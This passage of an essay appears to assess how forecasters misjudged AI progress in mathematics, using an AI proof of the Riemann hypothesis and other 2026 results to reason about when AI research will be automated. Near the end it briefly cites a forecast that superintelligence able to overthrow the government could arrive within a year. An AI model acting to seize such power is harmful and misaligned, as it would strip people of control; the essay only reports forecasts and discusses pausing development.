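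Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems as a group were less extreme. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered a question about these problems in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey (LEAP, 2025). The median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey.

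Some forecasts were low because of the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because a solution counted only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted it, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. His 2% will probably look good when the question closes, even though AI has already helped to prove two of the problems. Under the same rule, a forecast for the end of 2030 covers only proofs published by the end of 2028. Mayland's forecast for that date was 40%, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were both about 20%.

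His number was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. One was solved within a few months of the date Hassabis suggested, but not by DeepMind.

Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), asked when an AI working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033, with a 39% chance of a date before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance of a date before 2030 had fallen to 27%. In between, AI had reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Fewer than twenty people had forecast on either date, so a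 few people joining or leaving could explain the change, but the news from mathematics plainly hadn't made the forecast earlier.

Even after the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, Understanding AI reports. If an event given a 10% chance happens, that alone doesn't show the forecaster was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. Stronger evidence of error is that nearly all the missed forecasts on mathematics were too late. The widest survey was among the least accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that in December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind.

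### FrontierMath

Benchmarks make forecasts easier to score because nobody has to decide what counts as a solution. Problems in the FrontierMath benchmark might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, and a program can check the answers.

At first the best models solved 2% of the FrontierMath problems. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the result came out. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives an overall median forecast of 40% for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%.

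Longer-range forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by then.

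Todd traces his mistake to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often settled on a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the curve. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months and keeps doubling, it reaches 32% after two years. Someone who instead adds two percentage points every six months expects 10%. (The doubling has to stop as the score nears 100%, but a forecaster starting from 2% has a long way to go before that matters.)

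### Litt's bets

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu wins if, by early 2030, an AI can write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, repeatedly and without human help, for about $100,000 each. Litt offered three-to-one odds, which implied that he gave AI a 25% chance.

In a later interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that 25% now felt a little low. He had also decided that the bet was a very poor test of whether AI would be better than people at mathematical research in general. Some mathematicians publish in the *Annals* every year and Litt had done so only once, but he could still prove theorems they couldn't because he thinks about mathematics differently. An AI might be like them, extremely productive in some areas and of little use in others.

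Besiroglu now looks likely to win, more than three years early. OpenAI's ten August results cost about $200 each in tokens, and some, such as the first groups known not to be sofic, seem strong enough for a leading journal. The remaining doubt is mostly about human involvement, since people helped prepare the manuscripts.

Litt was more pessimistic about the famous problems. He gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years, and predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem on its own in that time. OpenAI's staff steered the agents that solved Navier–Stokes, so he could argue that the second prediction still stands. But he lost an even-money bet, made against Matt Schwartz in December 2024, that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The proof came six weeks before the deadline.

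Litt's reasoning held up better than his dates. He thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should look like a known proof of the similar statement about polynomials. Alpöge and Claude adapted such a proof, though not the one Litt had in mind. Litt also said he wouldn't be surprised to see AI do high-quality mathematical research once it could handle software projects that take a person six months. By early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt was reporting that AI had done useful work on about that scale in his own software trials.

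### How much AI research help explains

AI's help with research can't explain why o3 surprised forecasters, since AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code then and nothing suggests that OpenAI was far ahead. The forecasters underrated training on checkable answers, or at least did not foresee that people would find such an effective way to do it.

The later misses on FrontierMath came while AI help was growing, but they were too large for it to be the main cause. Todd's figure for the end of 2026 was out of date within about four months, before faster research could have made much difference. A rough estimate from METR's figures for Anthropic is that without the extra AI help, the 94% score would have arrived around April 2027 instead of September 2026. Even then, it would have been far above the score the experts expected in 2030.

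We can use the same figures to split the error in the Riemann hypothesis forecast into two parts, one from misjudging how much AI progress the proof required and one from misjudging how fast that progress would come. In November 2025, the Metaculus median was 34 years away. For someone who thought the proof depended on AI and expected AI to improve at its old rate, that meant the proof required 34 baseline-years of progress. Over the next year, Anthropic's models made about 1.9 baseline-years of progress, which was enough for the proof. So overestimating the required progress accounts for about 32 of the 33 years between the forecast date and the proof, and underestimating the pace accounts for less than one. Even at a speed-up of 3, the highest METR thought plausible, the pace would account for only two years.

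Metaculus users didn't forecast in baseline-years, and many were probably guessing when a human would find a proof. But no plausible amount of AI help in 2026 would turn an error of months into one of decades.

### Training or difficulty

It is hard to tell whether forecasters underestimated how much training would improve models or overestimated how hard the problems were, because either mistake makes a forecast too late. Suppose a forecaster thinks a proof needs 30 units of skill and that models gain one unit a year. If the proof comes after two years, we can't tell from the date alone whether models gained 15 units a year or the proof needed only two units.

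Forecasts made shortly before a milestone are more useful here because the models have little time to improve in between. Tao made his remark five weeks before the proof, when models had nearly completed FrontierMath and OpenAI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Even at 1.9 times the old rate, models would make less than ten weeks' worth of progress in five weeks. An error of 24 years must therefore have come mostly from misjudging the problem or what the models could already do with it.

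Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March that he expected the problem to be hard because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. He may well have been right about what a proof would need, since the proof draws on several distant fields. If so, his mistake was to assume that AI couldn't do what takes people generations.

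In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. He had never expected to see even that weaker result in his lifetime. A problem that people have failed to solve because it needs a very long argument, or knowledge of five specialities at once, may be easier for a model than its reputation suggests.

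Litt's interview also shows the difference between the two mistakes. When an interviewer pointed out that FrontierMath would probably be saturated by the end of the following year if the trend continued, Litt didn't dispute the trend, but said that saturating the benchmark was somehow not relevant to the exploratory research they were discussing. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing truly new insights. Both men could have forecast the benchmark perfectly and still have expected AI to solve open problems later than it did.

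Some of the error in the short-range forecasts came from missing information, because outsiders didn't know how good the unreleased models were or that Alpöge had been working on the problem since 6 October. Claude also lacked this information. When someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05%, and later recognised that it should have treated the question itself as a hint that a proof already existed.

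Forecasts also depend on how much effort people are expected to put into a problem. Litt thought that many open problems mainly lack attention and that a "Manhattan project" would solve them quickly. He didn't extend this to the Millennium problems, but OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes was roughly that kind of effort. A forecaster who judged both the problem and the models correctly could still have predicted too late a date by assuming that nobody would spend millions of dollars on one theorem.

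### Forecasts that started from training

Jacob Hilton based his forecast on training with checkable answers and left out the research loop. In 2026 he wrote that, if anything, he had underestimated the pace of progress. But the progress he was reacting to included the AI help that his condition excludes, so his remark doesn't show that his conditional forecast was too late. By METR's figures, without the extra AI help, Anthropic's models would have made only about 15 months' worth of progress at the old pace in the 13 months before the Riemann proof. Hilton may also have placed the milestone too far away, but nobody can check that until a system meets his standard.

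An undated essay, *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, starts from a similar idea, that pure mathematics gives a system almost unlimited opportunity to practise against itself. It argues that it would be quite surprising if superhuman AI mathematicians did not arrive within ten years. Both forecasts look far better than a median forecast of 2054. This modestly supports the view that most people underrated the training, but with so many forecasts, some were bound to be close. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also foresaw the advances in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction pure fantasy.

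### From baseline-years to dates

Number theorists already make reasonably accurate forecasts for one kind of problem. Litt described colleagues who work out how much computing power a search needs, assume that computers keep improving at their usual rate, and predict the year in which the search will become feasible. This works because they know both how much more computing power they need and how fast it grows. If a search needs eight times today's computing power, and computing power doubles every two years, the search becomes feasible in six years.

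A forecaster can treat other mathematical milestones the same way by estimating the distance in baseline-years and then choosing a speed. The distance will be a guess, so it should be a range. With a constant speed-up factor, the waiting time is the distance divided by the factor. If the factor starts at 1 and doubles every year, the progress made after t years is

(2^t − 1) / ln 2

For a milestone five baseline-years away, 2^t has to reach about 4.47, which takes 2.16 years. The table applies this calculation to milestones at several distances from October 2025. The dates illustrate the method and are not predictions.

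| Distance in baseline-years | No speed-up | Constant factor of 2 | Factor starts at 1 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| 5 | October 2030 | April 2028 | December 2027 |
| 10 | October 2035 | October 2030 | October 2028 |
| 20 | October 2045 | October 2035 | September 2029 |

The research loop explains only part of the difference between the two columns. To isolate its effect, a forecaster needs to compare the speed of progress with and without the loop, which METR's figures put at about 1.9 and 1.18 times the baseline. A milestone five baseline-years from October 2025 would then arrive around June 2028 with the loop and around January 2030 without it, a difference of about 19 months.

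The same conversion applies to Hilton's forecast, which spans four to eight baseline-years. At a steady 1.9 baseline-years per calendar year, his period would move from 2029–2033 to roughly the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. Even if he is right about how much progress is needed, superhuman mathematics could arrive before the dates he gave.

### Near and distant milestones

When the factor doubles every year, the research loop saves only three months on a milestone one baseline-year away. It saves almost three years on one that is five away and seven years on one that is ten away. A higher speed has longer to build up a lead on the way to a distant milestone, and the speed itself keeps rising. Over a short distance, the loop barely has time to get going. (A milestone may be near partly because of earlier AI help, but AI help still to come can't bring it much closer.)

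A slowdown also delays distant milestones much more than near ones. If the research loop stayed off and tighter chip supplies cut progress to half a baseline-year per year from October 2029, the milestone ten baseline-years away would slip from 2035 to 2041. Depending on the loop, that milestone could arrive in 2028 or in 2041, while the milestone one baseline-year away would arrive in 2026 either way.

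A strong research loop reduces the effect of mistakes about difficulty. With no speed-up, a forecaster who thinks a problem is five baseline-years away when it is really ten will be wrong by five years. If the speed-up factor doubles every year, the same mistake makes the forecast wrong by only ten months. A forecaster who is sure the loop will be strong can therefore estimate a theorem's difficulty roughly, but one who expects it to stay weak needs to estimate it well, which is what forecasters have done worst.

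The conversion can also test other people's forecasts. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the probability on a real-money prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The deadline was then about 13 months away. At METR's speed-up of 1.9, AI would make about two baseline-years of progress in that time, or a little over three if the factor started at 2 and doubled over the year. The new probability is therefore reasonable only if P versus NP is probably within two or three baseline-years of being settled, about as close as the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be in October 2025. The Riemann proof is a good reason to suspect that other famous problems are nearer than they look, but it provides little evidence about how near P versus NP is. There is more evidence about how near the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture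 are, because OpenAI has published special cases of both.

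## What mathematical success says about when AI research will be automated

After the Riemann proof, many people revised their forecasts for AI research as well as for other theorems. The proof is weaker evidence about AI research than about other theorems, because a system can be excellent at proofs and still be poor at deciding which experiments to run.

### Reactions to the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, took the proof as a warning about AI research. thezvi quotes him as saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is.

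The Riemann hypothesis already had a special place in discussions of AI risk. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI turning the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. When AI solves a few famous problems out of many, they may be the ones that happen to suit it. That is less of a concern here, because people singled out this problem before seeing which problems AI could solve easily. But they chose it because it was famous and mathematicians had failed to prove it, and nobody had shown that proving it takes the same skills as AI research.

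Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much of AI research people can test. They can easily test code and small experiments, but not full-scale training runs or research directions, and AI agents had done badly at open-ended research. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to take over more of the engineering, but a weaker reason to expect full automation soon.

Others thought a takeoff, in which AI moves rapidly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, might already be under way. The commentator Dave Kasten called the proof the archetypal example of what to expect in a takeoff. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed other work from the same ten days in November, including a candidate framework for quantum gravity and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. It concluded that a threshold had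 clearly been crossed, although people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

Kasten may be right that a takeoff would produce such a proof, but the proof might also come without a takeoff. A reader of Hilton's post quoted a scenario that L Rudolf L published in February 2025, in which Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem by 2026 with little immediate effect on anyone except mathematicians. The proof would be strong evidence of a takeoff only if it were unlikely without one.

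Understanding AI raised the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But this limit would be less of an obstacle to automating AI research, because coding is a large part of the work in AI laboratories.

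### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, had already used mathematics to test their views about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt takeoff than Christiano did. In November 2021 they discussed whether AI would win gold at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%.

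Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He reasoned that such an early medal would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on steady growth in model size, in which case a determined effort might produce sudden gains in other fields too.

AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and a reader later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result. But the update should be smaller than those numbers suggest, because Christiano had originally said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The models won gold only in 2025, and that year they missed problem 6, the hardest under his rules.

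AlphaProof's success in 2024 doesn't change this. It solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorial that year, Christiano's rules replaced problem 6 with problem 3, which AlphaProof didn't solve. AI also went from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025, which looks more like steady progress than a sudden jump.

Christiano had given a gold medal a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano therefore suggested that a medal should double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to his own. By the same rule, Christiano's relative credibility would have risen by about a tenth without a medal. One reader thought doubling was far too much for a question that each man had considered for a few hours, and proposed an increase of 5%. Christiano basically agreed that doubling was unreasonable as a general rule, and called the bet mostly a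 test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

The same caution applies to the Riemann hypothesis. Most forecasters badly misjudged how much AI progress the proof would take, but they may have been wrong only about how hard the theorem was. If so, they can correct that error without changing their views about takeoff.

### Evidence without a causal link

An AI's proof about prime numbers can be evidence about when AI research will be automated, even though the proof itself does nothing to automate it. The same general models, training methods and computing power contribute to both mathematical success and the automation of AI research.

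Suppose an observer thinks current training methods are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, there is a 40% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. If they are weak, both chances are 10%. In either case, neither event affects the other. Before any proof, the observer gives automation a 30% chance, the average of 50% and 10%.

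The proof is four times as likely if the methods are strong as if they are not, so it raises the chance that they are strong from 50% to 80%. This raises the forecast for automation to 42%, even though the proof did not help cause automation.

An employee who already knew that the methods were strong would have put automation at 50% both before and after the proof. Further theorems also become less informative. Another proof with the same probabilities would raise the outside observer's forecast only from 42% to 48%. No number of theorems could raise it above 50%, because even with strong methods there is a 50% chance that something else, such as poor research taste or a shortage of chips for experiments, prevents automation by 2028.

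This helps explain why Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, was only slightly shaken by the news and mostly kept his views. Earlier mathematical results had already prompted most of the change in his thinking. In December 2024, Yudkowsky had urged people to imagine hearing that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and to react right away instead of waiting for the news. Mowshowitz replied that people should save some of their shock for the day itself, since the date is informative too. Someone who was sure that AI would eventually find a proof, but expected it in 2035, still learned something in 2026.

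### The update in odds

Odds make the size of such an update easier to calculate. A 30% chance of full automation by a given date is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if automation will happen by that date, divided by the chance of seeing it if automation won't. With a ratio of 1, the forecast stays at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. A ratio of 2 raises the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%, and a ratio of 4 raises them to 12 to 7, or 63%.

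A ratio of 1 makes sense for someone who already knew how good the models were. It would also make sense if a specialised prover such as AlphaProof had found the proof, or if the only remaining obstacle to automation was something a proof gives no evidence about, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

For a ratio of 2, the observer might give the proof a 40% chance if automation is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. The same general models write proofs and training code, so stronger models make both the proof and automation more likely. But practice on checkable problems and guidance from a good mathematician might be enough to produce the proof even if automation is far away, which is close to Hilton's scenario. The more convincing his argument is, the weaker the proof is as evidence that the automation of AI research is near, because the proof was fairly likely either way.

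A ratio of 4 requires the proof to be unlikely unless automation is near, with a probability of, say, 40% if it is near and 10% if it is not. Alpöge chose the approach, and METR's figures imply that the extra AI help in building the model brought the proof forward by months. This ratio would be reasonable if Claude had instead chosen the approach itself and recovered from weeks of failed attempts without help, as a researcher in an AI laboratory has to, or if the proof could not have come for years without AI's help in building the model.

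In the example with strong and weak methods, the ratio was only 1.7. The proof was four times as likely under strong methods, but strong methods led to automation only half the time. The ratio would be close to 4 only if strong methods made automation by 2028 almost certain and weak ones made it almost impossible. A ratio of about 2 therefore seems generous for the Riemann proof, and someone who had followed the earlier results should use a lower one.

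Applying the ratio again for every theorem would also be a mistake, because similar models and methods produced the Navier–Stokes proof, the October release and the Riemann proof. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence, with a ratio of 2 each, would raise the forecast from 30% to 77%, but most of that increase would come from counting the same fact repeatedly.

The calculation should also include evidence that automation is far away. If the agents' failures at open-ended research were twice as likely with automation far away as with it near, their likelihood ratio would be one half. Multiplying that by the proof's ratio of 2 gives 1, so the forecast would stay at 30%.

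### How forecasters moved during 2026

The forecasters who follow AI research most closely made large changes to their forecasts before the Riemann proof, mostly for reasons other than mathematics. For example, a month after the Olympiad medals, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that software progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without any very large jumps. The time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024.

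By early 2026, he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. In his post for Redwood Research, he wrote that several models in a row had beaten his expectations and that AI had completed software tasks that would take people months or years. He also expected much larger training runs that year. But he found that AI's taste and judgement were improving considerably more slowly than its general skill at carrying out tasks, and he had seen AI do a lot of stupid things while trying to automate research. He warned that his probabilities were unstable.

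Greenblatt drew his conclusions about AI research from software, which is closer to it than mathematics is. He believed that for easy-to-verify software, each doubling of the time horizon had become easier than the last.

In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton called it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on an accelerating fit to METR's time horizon data. This is compatible with Greenblatt's view, because Hilton was writing about METR's tasks and Greenblatt about tasks that are easier to check. Even so, the two views together are a reason not to assume that a curve from easy-to-verify work will hold for the rest of AI research.

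On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI research would be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, with 2031 as his median. This fits his earlier estimate, a probability of just under 30% by the end of 2028. He expected AI to beat people at every job within about a year of AI research being automated.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more sharply. Early in the year it focused on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's time horizon had been growing faster than the group expected, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon he thought an Automated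 Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

In August the group added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation shows how the coding method works. He thought AI made engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, it would reach 19 after about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, in May 2028.

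A much bigger change came from METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. All the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human researchers in the world without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

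Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from their full model, after they kept only the simulated paths that matched METR's estimate. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. These results are not fully independent, since several rely on METR's figure or on Anthropic's own data. If the true acceleration is only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

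In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, Greenblatt was about right. Mowshowitz also reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz's own forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* is more cautious, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people were belatedly responding to things Anthropic and OpenAI had already said.

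Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also predicts much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if development continues on its current path.

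Dwarkesh Patel was a sceptic in August. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still thinks current models' limited ability to learn makes them less useful at work.

The clearest disagreement after the Riemann proof was between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded a week after the proof came out, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation, apparently of work in general, was 2040. But he was optimistic about some of what models would learn to do, and expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store in 2027.

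Erdil doubts that AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips could keep accelerating progress. A mathematical proof offers little evidence about this, because it can show that models are capable of difficult technical work, but not how quickly ideas in AI research get harder to find or how many experiments each idea needs. Two people can therefore agree about what the Riemann proof shows and still make very different forecasts about whether progress would keep accelerating.

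Comparing changes in odds shows how strongly each forecaster responded to evidence, or said they would. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, raised his probability of artificial general intelligence by 2028 from 50% to 65% around the time of the November results, according to Inc. Russia. It is unclear how much of the change was due to the proof.

| Forecaster and event | Before | After | Implied ratio |
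|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's planned update on Olympiad gold: hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Christiano's planned update on Olympiad gold: transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt in early 2026: full automation by the end of 2028 | 15% | about 29% | 2.3 |
| Legg in November 2026: general AI by 2028 | 50% | 65% | 1.9 |

The ratios are surprisingly similar, given how different the evidence was. Greenblatt's evidence covers several months of model releases and his own software trials. If all of that justified a ratio of about 2.3, it is hard to see why one theorem should justify 4.

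### Mathematics and the wider economy

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Hilton mainly compared mathematics with the economy. He thought that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs, with world economic growth below 10% a year. He found it quite plausible that broad automation would lag superhuman mathematics by two to five years or more. Leaving aside any speedup from AI automating AI research, he doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

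One reason was that feedback is easier to get in mathematics. Lean can check a proof in minutes, but an AI that runs a small business may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Hilton expected companies to collect this sort of feedback eventually, wherever the work was valuable enough, but building the infrastructure could take several years. Most of the infrastructure they needed for mathematics already existed.

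He also made a rough calculation from revenue. AI companies earned around 0.01% of world output in 2025. OpenAI expected its revenue to grow tenfold in four years, and if all AI revenue grew that fast for eight years, it would reach about 1% of world output in 2033. This part of the forecast already looks too slow, because it assumes growth of about 1.8-fold a year, while revenue at the leading companies has been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. At fourfold a year, AI revenue would reach 1% of 2025 world output around the end of 2028, although such fast growth may not last. Revenue is also only a rough guide to automation, because customers can gain much more from AI than they pay for it.

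One of Hilton's readers thought superhuman mathematics might affect the economy more directly. Some industries might already be able to describe their products completely in mathematics, but build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than waiting ten years for a mathematician. With an AI that answered in hours, a company could try dozens of designs a day for about $1,000, instead of spending six months and $50,000 on each. The reader couldn't name such an industry, but another reader suggested protein design as a comparison. If there are many such industries, Hilton's lag could be short even without automated AI research.

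The November forecasts allow for almost none of Hilton's lag. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, barely a year after the Riemann proof. Their date is this early because they assume a strong research loop. Hilton left that loop out of his forecast, so they could be right without showing that he was wrong.

### If laboratories restrain AI-driven research

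Most of the early dates also assume that nobody slows AI development much on purpose. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group itself wants the industry to pause, or at least slow down a great deal, so its members can expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody intervenes and still hope it arrives much later.

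Christiano wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds the condition that researchers be better able to make AI do what people intend. Such a pause goes further than switching off the research loop because it would also stop people from improving training methods.

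The effect on forecasts depends on what the laboratories restrain. Suppose that, at the baseline rate of progress, a mathematical milestone is two years away and full automation of AI research is four years away. The table shows how many months each would take under different policies. The rates of 1.9 and 1.18 come from METR's figures for Anthropic, and the lowest rate assumes that hardware provides half of normal progress.

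| Policy | Baseline-years of progress per year | Mathematical milestone | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help keeps growing | Starts at 2 and doubles yearly | 9 months | 15 months |
| AI help stays at its present level | 1.9 | 13 months | 25 months |
| AI help returns to its 2025 level | 1.18 | 20 months | 41 months |
| Training methods stay fixed, but chip supplies keep growing | 0.5 | 48 months | 96 months |

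The distances are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If AI help keeps growing, automation follows the theorem within six months. If training methods stay fixed, automation takes another four years after the theorem. Restraint delays both the theorem and automation, but it lengthens the period in which AI is far better at mathematics than at running its own research.

The gap could be even wider, because the table assumes that the same kind of progress leads to both milestones. Laboratories could stop training models on AI research tasks and continue training them on theorems. Even if they released no new models, mathematicians could run more copies of the existing ones, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes. Running more copies would help much less with fully automating AI research if the models lack research taste.

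Restricting AI-driven AI research without also restricting AI-driven mathematics would be hard, because the same general models do both and some theorems, such as those about matrix multiplication, could reduce the computation needed for training. A rule against AI-driven AI research would have to cover how people use a model as well as what they train it on.

If the use of AI in research is restricted, forecasts also have to distinguish what AI can do from what companies allow it to do. A laboratory might have a model that could replace all its researchers but be forbidden to use it that way. By the AI Futures Project's definition, the laboratory would probably have a Superhuman AI Researcher, even though people were still doing the research. New theorems from AI would be some evidence that such a model existed, but they wouldn't indicate whether anyone was using it to do AI research.

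A long period of restraint would also come closer to testing Hilton's claim than anything in 2026 did. If laboratories kept AI out of their research while chip supplies grew and people went on improving the methods, any further progress towards vastly superhuman mathematics would happen without AI contributing to AI research.
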